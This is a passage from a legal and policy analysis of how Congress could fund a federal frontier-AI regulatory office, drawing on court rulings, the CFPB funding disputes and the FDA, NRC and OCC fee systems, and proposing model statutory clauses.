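The nondelegation argument arises only if Congress gave the office a power to charge, and challengers have had more success arguing that Congress gave no such power. The tariffs in *Learning Resources*, for example, rested on the president's power to "regulate" imports under the 1977 emergency law.

Chief Justice John Roberts gave reasons that would apply equally to an AI agency. Agencies routinely regulate without taxing, and the Supreme Court pointed out that when Congress wants to grant both powers, it names them separately. The 1977 law lists nine things a president may do, and none of the eight listed alongside "regulate" raises revenue. The law also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of it unconstitutional. In other laws Congress has used words such as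 "duty" and often added limits, like the cap of 15% for 150 days on a temporary import surcharge.

In a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined, Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, applies with particular force to the power to raise money. He cited the government's claim that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

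The government's best precedent was a 1976 decision that let a president impose "license fees" on imports under a law allowing him to "adjust" them. The Supreme Court distinguished that law, which referred to duties and let the president take whatever action he thought necessary, and refused to extend the decision. A drafter should not count on a broad verb like "adjust" to support a charge again.

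Judge Sorokin used much the same reasoning in ruling against the $100,000 H-1B payment, although the government calls that charge a fee. As of August 2026, the ruling was on appeal and the government could not collect the payment.

Whether the government can keep collecting a charge during an appeal depends partly on luck. Lower courts also ruled against the tariffs, but they paused their own rulings, and the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision on 20 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An AI office with a doubtful power to charge could lose its income on the day a district judge ruled against it.

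A regulator can make companies pay without a clear power to charge them by requiring them to pay for their own monitoring. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the monitors they had to carry. Federal fisheries law lets the government require observers on fishing boats, but it expressly provides for charges in only a few fisheries, and Atlantic herring is not one of them. Lower courts had upheld the rule by deferring to the agency's reading of the law, as the 1984 precedent *Chevron* required. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the two cases back without deciding whether the boats had to pay. In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island, hearing one of those cases, upheld the rule again, this time without deferring to the agency.

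Unlike the importers and the visa sponsors, the herring boats paid private monitoring companies, not the government. Their payments were a cost of obeying a rule, like the price of a life raft. On the same reasoning, an AI office with a clear power to require outside audits could probably make developers pay the auditors, but that reasoning would not let it bill developers for its own salaries. Courts no longer defer to an agency's view of an unclear statute, so the office could not count on a judge to accept a regulation that filled a gap in its fee clause.

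### Three clauses for the example office

The three clauses below all use the word "fees", so each gives the office some power to charge. They differ in how much they let the Director decide.

| Clause | Under the majority's test | Under the dissent's test |
|---|---|---|
| "fees the Director considers appropriate" | Doubtful; a court would probably narrow it | Safe only for charges tied to a cost or service |
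| "fees sufficient to recover the reasonable costs of this Act" | Passes if the Act's duties have clear limits | Probably passes, as a fee for regulatory costs |
| The same, with a yearly ceiling | Passes easily | Passes as a fee, and has a chance even as a tax |

A judge would probably not strike down the "appropriate" clause, because courts try to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional. The clause also resembles the OCC's law, which Kagan cited as one that a numerical rule would wrongly endanger. But Congress tied the OCC's charges to carrying out its responsibilities, and this clause gives no purpose, total or list of payers. A court would more likely limit the clause to charges for services, as the Supreme Court did with a vague power in its 1974 cable decision. The office could then bill for its model reviews but not for writing rules or handling incident reports. Gorsuch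 would allow charges that matched a cost or a service, and would treat anything above that as a tax with no rate.

The "sufficient" clause ties the total to the office's reasonable costs. If those costs are $120 million, the Director cannot collect $200 million, and a developer can ask a court to check the amount. The July text of the FRONTIER Act already uses similar words for its small registration fee, so the fee would probably survive a delegation challenge.

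But the clause has no rule for dividing the total among the companies. Equal shares would cost each of the six developers $20 million, which is 2% of Developer F's revenue and about 26 times what F would owe under a split by revenue. Congress told the FCC to collect on an "equitable and nondiscriminatory" basis, and it gave the Secretary of Transportation three measures to choose from. A clause with no such rule might survive, since the OCC's does, but the omission is the weakest part of this draft, and one line would fix it.

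A yearly ceiling makes the clause similar to the pipeline law in *Skinner*. Gorsuch described *Skinner* as an easy case because Congress had set a numerical limit on the total. A ceiling would therefore give the office some protection if a court with his views decided that the charge is a tax, though not complete protection, because he thinks a domestic tax usually needs a rate.

The ceiling can also leave the office short of money. If Congress fixed it at $130 million and the office's costs grew by 10% a year, the office would hit it the following year. A contested order to suspend a model could use up the margin sooner. The pipeline law's ceiling of 105% of the year's appropriation moves with the budget and would be $126 million in this example, but it works only if Congress also appropriates money to the office each year.

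Put together, a clause with the best chance in front of either group of justices might read:

> (a) For each fiscal year, the Director shall collect from large frontier developers assessments that together are sufficient to recover the reasonable costs of carrying out the duties listed in this Act.
>
> (b) The Director shall divide that total among the developers in proportion to their revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer owes its share whether or not the office provided it a service that year.
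>
> (c) The total for a fiscal year may not exceed 105 percent of the amount appropriated for those duties for that year.
>
> (d) The Director shall subtract any excess from the next year's total and, subject to subsection (c), add any shortfall.

The last sentence of (b) addresses the 1974 power company decision, in which the Court rejected annual charges on companies that had received no service. The words "duties listed in this Act" tie the total to a limited programme. Paragraph (d) copies the FCC's practice of correcting mistakes in the next bill.

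Congress could go further and copy the barium dioxide tariff by setting the rate itself, at 77 cents per $1,000 of revenue, and letting the Director raise or lower it by up to half to match the office's costs. Gorsuch has described that structure with approval, since Congress chooses the rate and the official moves it only within numerical bounds. At the industry's current revenue, the fee would raise between $60 million and $180 million. But that revenue could grow much faster than the office's costs. If it doubled while costs stayed at $120 million, the Director would already be charging the lowest rate allowed, and any further growth would bring in more than the office needs until Congress passed a new rate.

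## Decide where the money goes and who controls spending

The model clause would let the Director collect $120 million a year from the six developers, but the office could not spend any of it. Congress must separately grant the power to spend, and neither the clause nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act does so.

### Why the Treasury gets the money by default

The Appropriations Clause covers money drawn from the Treasury, and the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, now 31 U.S.C. § 3302, stops agencies from avoiding the clause by keeping their receipts elsewhere. Anyone who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything, unless another law lets the agency keep it. An official who holds money back can lose their job.

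If the example office charged developers $48 million for model reviews under the 1952 Act, all of it would go into the general fund, and the office would still need an appropriation to pay its testers. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would probably go into the general fund too.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, also applies a rule against "augmentation". Under this rule, an agency may not add to its appropriation from outside sources without permission from Congress, because when Congress gives an office $120 million, it is also deciding that the office should not spend $150 million. The rule covers indirect payments too. If the office settled a case by having a developer buy it a computing cluster instead of paying a fine, it would probably break the rule.

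Congress can lift both restrictions in one sentence if the sentence is explicit. Under 31 U.S.C. § 1301(d), a law may be read as making an appropriation only if it specifically states that it does. GAO accepts that a law meets this requirement if it puts receipts in a particular fund and makes the fund available for particular expenses, even if it never uses the word "appropriation."

### How little an appropriation has to contain

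The leading case on the Appropriations Clause is the Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis and funded it outside the yearly budget process. Each quarter, the bureau's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs, or about $734 million in fiscal 2022. The bureau may keep what it doesn't spend.

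Trade associations for payday lenders challenged a 2017 rule on their loans by attacking the bureau's funding. They won in the federal appeals court in New Orleans, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two on 16 May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending "from a specified source of public money for designated purposes". The bureau's statute met this test because it specified both a source and a purpose.

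The lenders objected that the bureau chose its own budget. Thomas answered that Congress had chosen it by setting the cap, and that the first Congresses often appropriated sums "not exceeding" a figure. In 1803 Congress gave President Jefferson up to $50,000 for gunboats, and he reported spending none of it. The lenders also argued that an appropriation must expire, so that either chamber can stop an agency by doing nothing. But the Constitution sets a time limit only for the army, at two years, and the early customs service and Post Office were funded by fees and postage without a yearly vote.

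Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, added that no federal bank regulator is funded through ordinary yearly appropriations. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson explained that Congress might want to fund a regulator outside that process because powerful companies could use the annual budget fight to weaken it. Frontier AI developers could use budget fights against their regulator in the same way.

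Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had left the clause with almost no force, since Congress could now let an agency draw unlimited money forever. He objected to the bureau's combination of permanent funding, a director who picks the amount, money from bodies the bureau does not regulate, and a reserve that had grown to nearly $340 million by September 2022. He considered the bank regulators different because they charge firms that they supervise or that use their services.

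An AI office funded by assessments on developers would therefore be easier to defend than the CFPB, even to the dissenters. Alito also stressed that the early fee-funded agencies had narrow jobs and sent their surpluses to the Treasury. The model clause instead subtracts any surplus from the next year's bill, which at least keeps a large reserve from building up.

### What happened to the bureau after it won

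The victory did not protect the bureau's budget for long. In July 2025 Congress lowered the percentage in the funding formula from 12% to 6.5%, which cut the cap for fiscal 2025 from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The change was part of a budget reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Opponents of the bureau had tried since 2011 to move it into the yearly budget, but they were able to cut its funding by changing only the percentage.

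The second threat came from the bureau's own leadership. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting director in February 2025 and asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the rest of the year, so the bureau spent its reserves. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that gave the bureau a reason to stop asking altogether. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains that the opinion read "combined earnings" to mean profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings to give the bureau.

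Three federal judges rejected that reading within nine months:

- On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington held that the supposed lapse in funding did not excuse the bureau from an earlier injunction that kept it running (Orrick's *District court clarifies CFPB must request funding from the Fed* (2026)).
- On 13 March 2026 Judge Edward Davila in California ruled for three nonprofits that rely on the bureau. He found that Congress had wanted funding "insulated from partisan politics", the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.
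- On 25 September 2026 Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled for 21 states and the District of Columbia. She held that "combined earnings" means revenue before expenses, and that the director has a duty to request funds (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*).

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the profits reading, arguing among other things that treating all revenue as earnings creates a problem under the Appropriations Clause. That argument is hard to reconcile with Thomas's definition, because revenue is as much an identifiable source as profit. The government made a better argument in *New York v Vought Defendants Opposition Motion For Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), that the statute contains no specific order to request money. The statute does order the Federal Reserve to pay, but only the amount that the director has determined.

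The rulings kept the bureau funded, though it received less each quarter. Vought requested $145 million in January 2026 and $75.8 million in the spring, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). In July he requested $51.7 million, which the Federal Reserve paid within three days. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026), he wrote that he was asking only to obey the injunction and thought the bureau could manage with much less. The year's total was $272.5 million, about 58% of the reduced cap. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that Vought had told Congress the bureau needed $279.6 million for work the law requires, slightly more than it received.

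By late September Mark Paoletta was the CFPB's acting director, and the Oregon ruling requires him to request the necessary funds, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). The bureau had already appealed the California ruling in May (Orrick, *CFPB files notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in funding dispute*, 2026). Vought also wants Congress to fund the bureau through yearly appropriations (Orrick, 2026).

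An AI office would face the same risk from a Director who wanted it to fail. The model clause avoids the dispute over "earnings" because it funds the office from assessments, and it orders the Director to collect them. But it bases the total on the reasonable costs of the office's duties, so a Director who neglects those duties would have few costs to cover. Congress could set a minimum, such as 90% of the previous year's total. The Director could still leave the money unspent, and someone would then have to sue. The states in the Oregon case argued that they would lose data and systems that federal law guarantees them. If an AI statute gave states a right to see incident reports, they could probably sue on similar grounds.

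### Three arrangements for an AI office

Congress could complete the model clause with any one of these endings:

> **Standing appropriation.** (e) The Director shall deposit the assessments in a separate fund in the Treasury. The fund is available to the Director, without further appropriation and until spent, for the duties listed in this Act.
>
> **Yearly release.** (e) The Director may spend the assessments only to the extent and in the amounts that appropriations Acts provide in advance.
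>
> **Ordinary budget.** (e) The Director shall deposit the assessments in the general fund of the Treasury.

With the first ending, the office keeps working until Congress passes a law to stop it. A president who supports the office can veto that law, but a hostile majority that also holds the White House can stop the office within weeks by changing a single figure. This ending would need a different ceiling in paragraph (c), because there would be no yearly appropriation to measure it against. A dollar ceiling that rises with an index of pay, like the CFPB's, would work. The office would need some start-up money to pay the staff who send out the first bills.

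With the second ending, the developers still pay, but the House or the Senate can stop the spending by failing to pass a bill. FDA user fees work this way, with some further conditions. Congress can release less than the office collects, as it did for years with the fees that inventors pay to the Patent Office. It can also use the yearly appropriations process to require or forbid specific activities, including rulemaking, according to the Congressional Research Service. A spending bill could therefore bar the office from finishing its rule on safety frameworks.

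Some people would see that as an advantage. The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court's CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024) welcomes the ruling for the CFPB but says time limits on agency funding are generally a good idea. An AI office with the power to suspend a commercial product would need some check, and a yearly vote is a familiar one, but the vote can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

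The third ending separates the office's budget from the charge altogether. Congress would appropriate $120 million from the general fund, and the assessments would reimburse the Treasury. The office then loses nothing if a developer refuses to pay or wins a lawsuit. But the charge no longer pays for a programme directly, which weakens the argument that it is not a revenue measure, so a bill with this ending should start in the House.

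| | Standing appropriation | Yearly release | Ordinary budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off the money? | Congress, by passing a law; a Director who collects little; a court that blocks the charge | Either chamber, by passing nothing; a court that blocks the charge | Either chamber, by passing nothing |
| How fast? | When the law or court order takes effect, though a reserve can cover several months | 1 October, or when a stopgap bill runs out | 1 October, or when a stopgap bill runs out |
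| What happens in a shutdown? | The office stays open | It closes, except for emergencies, unless it has money left from earlier years | It closes, except for emergencies, unless it has money left from earlier years |
| What if a court blocks Developer A's $46 million? | The office loses 38% of its income | The same, unless Congress makes up the difference | The Treasury loses the money and the office carries on |

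The shutdown rules come from the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not appropriated or to accept unpaid work. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten human life or property, but not for regular work that can wait. Staff could probably keep working during a shutdown to respond to a stolen model or a loss of control over an AI system, but routine testing would be harder to justify.

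The example office, which does 12 reviews a year, would have missed one or two during the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025. If the law required a review before release, those models would have stayed off the market, so developers may have their own reasons to prefer a standing appropriation.

A new office is especially exposed under the second and third endings. When Congress cannot agree on a budget, it usually passes a stopgap that continues last year's funding, and an office that did not exist last year would normally get nothing from it.

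Whichever option Congress chooses, an agency normally cannot spend its money until the White House budget office releases it in instalments. Congress exempted the CFPB and the OCC, which regulates national banks, from that control. An AI office should have the same exemption, although the exemption could not protect the CFPB once the budget director was also running the bureau.

A standing appropriation seems best for work that cannot stop, mainly incident reports and emergency orders. Congress could fund that part permanently and release the rest each year. With a $120 million budget, even $30 million in permanent funding would keep a core staff in place through a long shutdown.

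### Gifts, loaned staff and free computing

Under the rule against augmentation, an agency needs authority from Congress to accept gifts. An AI office in the Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would put it, might already have that authority. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1522, the Secretary of Commerce may accept gifts of property to help the department's work. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund that the Secretary can spend. The department must follow the donor's terms as closely as possible, which gives the donor some say over the work.

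A developer could therefore probably give the office a rack of chips. It is less clear whether the developer could give free time on its own servers, because that is a service and the law refers only to property. GAO lets agencies accept free services from people who agree in writing never to ask for payment, but that exception deals with unpaid workers and may not cover cloud computing.

Borrowing staff from companies is harder. 18 U.S.C. § 209 makes it a crime for a company to pay a federal employee's salary for government work, and for the employee to accept it. The main law on staff exchanges allows loans from state governments, universities and some nonprofits, but not from companies. Even with an exemption, conflict-of-interest law would generally bar a loaned engineer from taking part in decisions that affect their employer's finances. In a market with six developers, that could also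 rule out testing competitors' models.

Federal laboratories have more freedom because a cooperative research agreement (15 U.S.C. § 3710a) lets them accept money, staff, services and property from a company for a joint project. NIST used such agreements for the consortium it formed around its AI institute in 2024, and a federal testing centre could probably use them too. An office that mainly writes rules and licenses verifiers would struggle to qualify as a laboratory. Joint research with a company it might later have to suspend would also look bad, even if lawful.

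Unless Congress forbids it, the Commerce Department could use its gift power to accept things from the developers it regulates. Congress could bar gifts from any company the Act covers and separately require each developer to provide, at its own expense, the access and computing power needed to test its models. Because this would be a legal duty, like the requirement for monitors on herring boats, a developer could not withdraw the help when a test went badly. The statute would have to state that duty clearly.

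## Charge for each review: the FDA and nuclear models

A charge for each model review may be the easiest fee to defend in court, but it would be an unreliable way to fund a whole office. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, charge companies for reviews, but each gets more than three-quarters of its fee income from yearly charges, which companies owe whether or not they ask for a review.

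### What drug companies pay

Congress created the FDA's drug fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). At the time, the agency took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines were first approved outside the United States, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The FDA needed more reviewers, and companies wanted faster decisions. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says companies backed the fees on three conditions: the fees had to be reasonable, all the money had to go into improving reviews, and the FDA had to commit to target review times.

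A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, then a programme fee every year for each approved product. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. An application costs $4,600,753 if the drug needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that if it doesn't. The programme fee is $416,857 per product, and a company owes at most five for any one application. Both rates are slightly lower than the year before.

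Many applicants pay no application fee. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt, and a small company can get a waiver for its first application. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected the equivalent of 68 full application fees and waived or excepted another 51.

### How the FDA sets the rates

The FDA first calculates the total it needs, then derives the price of an application from it. According to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the agency began with a base of $1,434 million, carried over from the previous year's target. It added $72 million for inflation, $4 million for hiring and keeping specialists, $5 million for new posts and $41 million for other costs that Congress had listed in the statute, for a total of $1,556 million. The formula can also add money for a heavier workload, but it added none that year.

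The statute requires 20% of the total to come from application fees and 80% from programme fees. The FDA divided the 20% share, about $311 million, by 66.469, the average number of paying applications over ten years, to get an application fee of $4,682,003.

An average can be a poor forecast because the number of paying applications varies widely. It was as high as 82 in 2015 and as low as 45 in 2022. In fiscal 2024 application fees brought in $214 million, 25% less than the agency had forecast, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Programme fees came in 6% above forecast, so the total missed its target by only 0.12%. That offset was partly luck, since programme fees fell 5% short the next year. An agency funded only by application fees would have collected a quarter less than it forecast in 2024.

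The FDA also keeps a reserve. If it expects the reserve to cover less than 10 weeks of spending at the end of the year, it must raise the next year's fees, and if it expects the reserve to cover more than 14 weeks, it must lower them. The reserve lets reviewers keep working for a while if Congress fails to pass a budget.

The FDA pools the fees and states that they are "not a fee for service". They can fund inspections before approval, policy work connected with reviews and safety tracking for drugs already on sale, but not most enforcement after approval. The 1952 Act would not support a charge that broad, so the FDA relies on its own statute.

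### Three conditions on the money

Before the FDA can collect and spend the fees, it has to meet three legal conditions each year:

- Congress must appropriate at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses, leaving out the fees, as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2025 it appropriated $3.52 billion against a floor of $1.59 billion. If the appropriation falls below the floor, the FDA must refund the fees.
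- The year's appropriations act must specify how much the FDA may collect.
- The FDA must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2025 it spent $399 million against a floor of $288 million.

The two floors have only partly stopped Congress from using the fees to replace tax money, because the floors rise with inflation while the programme has grown much faster. In fiscal 2025, fees paid for 77% of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on reviewing drugs.

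The FDA has lost the use of some fees under the second condition. In several years before 2010 it collected more than the appropriations acts specified, and it still holds $78.9 million that it can't spend. Appropriations acts now include a phrase that appropriates any excess. If Congress must release an AI office's fees each year, the office's law should include the same phrase.

A drafter should be more careful about copying the refund rule. Suppose Congress paid $30 million of the example office's $120 million from general funds, let fees cover the other $90 million, and made $30 million the floor. A later Congress could then cut the appropriation by $1 million and force the office to refund all $90 million. A safer rule would reduce the fees in proportion to the cut, so a 3% cut in the appropriation would cost the office about 3% of its fees.

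### Deadlines and the five-year renewal

In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet performance goals, which it sets out in a "commitment letter" to Congress. Its main goals are to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. The fee pays for a timely decision, which can be a refusal. The Chamber of Commerce puts the median approval time today at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, and credits PDUFA for the change since 1992. More reviewers surely helped, but comparing 1992 with today can't separate the effect of the fees from that of other changes at the agency. Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines have also changed what the FDA decides.

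The FDA's power to collect the fees expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027, so it has to negotiate a new letter with the industry each time. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other members of the public.

On 20 May 2026, the FDA told patient and consumer groups that the last negotiating session was over (FDA 2026). The agency published the proposed letter on 14 August and took comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress then has about eight months to pass a law.

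The proposal that came out of the FDA's fee talks with industry includes policy changes, although the agency's slides, *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, describe the talks as including "no discussion of policy". The proposal would halve the application fee for a company that ran at least one early-stage trial in the United States and limit the small-business waiver to American companies, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains. It would also cut the base revenue by about $48 million. If an AI law expired on the same cycle, six developers could renegotiate the terms of their own supervision every five years, when the regulator's income was about to run out.

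### What nuclear licensees pay

The NRC charges for reviews under the 1952 Act and bills licensees for most of its remaining costs under a separate law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. That law tells it to recover about 100% of its budget, minus some activities that Congress has excluded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the current amounts:

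| | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Total budget | $971.5 million |
| Excluded activities, which taxpayers fund | $152.6 million |
| Fees for licensing, inspections and other specific services | $188.2 million |
| Yearly fees | $630.6 million |

The NRC mostly bills for specific services by the hour, at $337. It sets that rate by dividing $788.9 million in pay, support and overhead by the 2.34 million hours that its technical staff spend directly on their work. The pay of those staff makes up less than half of the $788.9 million, so when staff resigned in large numbers, the support and overhead costs were spread over fewer hours. As a result, the rate rose from $318 even though total costs fell.

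The yearly fee is effectively an assessment, because each of the country's 95 operating reactors is charged $5,554,000 for 2026 whether or not its owner asks the NRC for anything. The fee rises when income from hourly fees drops. The NRC expected to bill reactor companies $158.6 million for specific services in 2026, down from $174.1 million, partly because it had learned to review licence renewals in fewer hours. That drop was one of the main reasons the yearly fee went up by $235,000 per reactor. The companies that had their licences renewed saved money, but reactor owners as a group saved much less because of the higher yearly fee.

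Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, companies seeking approval for advanced reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate since 1 October 2025. The rate, now $154, covers only the pay of the reactor staff who do the work. Congress excluded the remaining overhead, $19.4 million in 2026, from the amount the NRC must recover through fees. Taxpayers therefore pay for the discount instead of other licensees. The Act also excluded $20.6 million of international work and the cost of reviewing certain sites for demonstration reactors.

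Following an executive order from President Trump, the NRC has also set fixed caps on its fees for some reviews, starting on 17 August 2026. The order did not change the NRC's duty to recover its budget, so the NRC will presumably recover the cost of any hours above a cap through its yearly fees, unless Congress excludes that cost from the duty. An AI law that gives small developers a discount should specify who pays the difference.

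### What the courts have required

In 1979, a federal appeals court accepted that a nuclear plant licence is a special benefit, because a utility can't run a plant without one. The NRC can therefore charge for the work behind the licence, including safety inspections and environmental reviews (Environmental Law Reporter's *Mississippi Power & Light Co. v. NRC* (1979)). Another appeals court, the First Circuit (1982), added that such charges pay for work that the utility requested and that helps it meet its legal obligations.

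That argument doesn't cover safety research or general rule-writing. In the mid-1980s Congress therefore ordered the NRC to collect 33% of its budget from licensees. The fees had to be "reasonably related to the regulatory service provided by the Commission" and fairly reflect the cost of that service (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States of America*, 1988). The NRC responded with a uniform yearly fee for reactors.

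Thirty-one licensees sued, arguing that a uniform fee violated the statute's standard and that, if the statute did allow it, Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its power to tax. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States of America* (1988). The Supreme Court decided *Skinner*, the pipeline case, the following spring, and then declined to hear the licensees' appeal. Under the *Florida Power* test, which is fairly easy to meet, a yearly fee can pay for work that no licensee asked for, as long as Congress has authorised the fee and the amount is reasonably related to the cost of regulating that kind of licensee.

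By 1993 Congress had raised the NRC's fee target to about 100% of its budget, and disputes had shifted to how the agency divided the fees among licensees. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a company that processed uranium for reactor fuel complained that foreign competition kept it from passing the fee on to its customers. The NRC had exempted universities partly because they couldn't pass the fee on either. The D.C. Circuit wanted a consistent reason for treating universities differently, though it did not require the agency to study every licensee's market. It also found that the NRC had not properly explained how it spread the cost of its work on low-level radioactive waste.

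The court sent the fee rule back for a better explanation but left it in force in the meantime, after weighing how serious the flaw was and how much disruption striking the rule down would cause. Courts now apply this test to federal rules of every kind. It would help a new AI office that had clear power to charge fees but explained poorly how it divided the costs, because the office could keep collecting while it fixed the explanation. It would probably not help an office with no power to charge, because a better explanation would not give it that power.

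### Twelve reviews or eight

If the example office charged $10 million for each review and did 12 in a year, it would collect its full $120 million. If developers submitted only eight models, it would be $40 million short. Most of its costs are salaries, so it couldn't save much by doing fewer reviews. It could raise the price to $15 million a review, but that would give developers a reason to submit even fewer models.

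A yearly fee closes the gap, and the two agencies suggest different ways to build it. The NRC row assumes that a review actually costs $4 million:

| | Income from 12 reviews | Income from 8 reviews | Gap with 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only, at $10 million each | $120 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| FDA split: $2 million a review, plus $96 million in yearly fees | $120 million | $112 million | $8 million |
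| NRC method: $4 million a review, with yearly fees for the rest | $48 million + $72 million | $32 million + $88 million | None, if the forecast is right |

Under the FDA's 20/80 split, the gap would be small enough for a reserve to cover. Ten weeks of the office's spending is about $23 million. The model clause would have to change to allow a reserve, because paragraph (d) requires the Director to subtract any excess from the next year's bills. A new office would also need a few years to build up the reserve.

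The NRC's method seems better for an AI office, because each developer pays the actual cost of testing its own models and the yearly fee covers the remaining costs. At $337 an hour, $4 million would pay for about eight people to review one model for a year. Good AI testers may cost more than $337 an hour, and the office would also have to bill for computing power.

If the office found a $40 million gap and split it among developers in proportion to revenue, Developer A would owe $15.4 million and Developer F about $256,000. The NRC charges every reactor the same amount, but it can do so only because reactors are fairly similar.

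### What an AI fee could attach to

The comparison with drugs is weakest on why companies pay. A drug company can't sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval, and the FDA won't accept the application until the company has paid. Federal law doesn't require approval for an AI model, so a developer that thought a review was too expensive could release the model without one.

Drug companies agreed to pay review fees in 1992 because slow reviews were costing them sales. AI developers aren't waiting in a review queue, so they would gain much less from a promise of faster reviews. That would change if Congress passed something like the Senate bill under negotiation, because developers waiting for clearance would care a great deal about how many testers the office had.

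Without an approval requirement, a fee could attach to several other things:

- **Registration.** By the reasoning of the 1979 nuclear case, the registration that the FRONTIER Act requires would be a benefit worth charging for, because a large developer could not operate a frontier model without it. The charge could cover only the small cost of registering companies, though.
- **A required test.** Congress could order developers to submit models for government testing before release without giving the office a veto. The office could bill for the test, much as the NRC bills for inspections.
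- **Verifiers' licences.** A private firm that wants to audit developers would need a licence, so this fee comes closest to the FDA's. There may be only a handful of applicants, and they would pass the cost on to the developers.
- **Being a large frontier developer.** This would work like the yearly reactor fee. It could raise the most money, and it needs its own statute.

The office shouldn't charge for incident reports, because a fee would discourage companies from filing them. A fee for voluntary tests would similarly discourage companies from taking part. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been less willing to let the American institute test their models if it had charged them.

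For most of the office's budget, the nuclear fees are a better precedent than the drug fees, since reactor owners pay every year for supervision. But the NRC can spread its costs over 95 reactors, and the office would have only six developers to charge.

A drafter who wants both charges could replace the first sentence of paragraph (b) in the model clause with this:

> (b) The Director shall charge each developer for the time staff spend testing its models, at a published hourly rate that covers pay and overhead, and for the computing power used. The Director shall divide the rest of the total among the developers in proportion to their revenue in the previous calendar year.

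The rest of the paragraph, which makes a developer owe its share even in a year with no service, should then refer only to the yearly fee. The ceiling in paragraph (c) would still cover both charges together, so the office could not exceed it by billing more hours.

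## Divide the cost among supervised firms: the financial model

The model clause splits the costs that hourly testing charges don't cover among firms according to revenue, but other rules are possible. Developer A has 60 times the revenue of Developer F, and bank supervisors deal with even wider gaps, since some banks serve one town and others hold trillions of dollars.

### Bank size and bank condition

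Under 12 U.S.C. § 16, the OCC may charge banks "necessary or appropriate" amounts. When dividing the cost, it may consider the nature and scope of a bank's activities, the amount and type of its assets, its financial and managerial condition, and anything else the Comptroller thinks appropriate.

Banks pay twice a year, on 31 March and 30 September. The OCC calculates each bill from the "call report", a financial statement banks already have to file. Under its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank pays a base amount for its size bracket plus a rate on its assets above the bottom of that bracket. The rate falls as banks get bigger, because a bank with twice the assets doesn't take twice the work to supervise.

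The OCC then adjusts the bill for the bank's condition, which examiners rate from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). A bank rated 3 pays 50% more, and one rated 4 or 5 pays double, but the surcharge covers only the first $250 billion of assets. If a group owns several banks, the smaller ones get 12% off. For special examinations, the OCC charges $137 an hour in 2026 (*Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*, 2025). The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* lowers the rate to $131 in January. That rate is well under half of the NRC's, probably because the assessments already cover most of the OCC's overhead.

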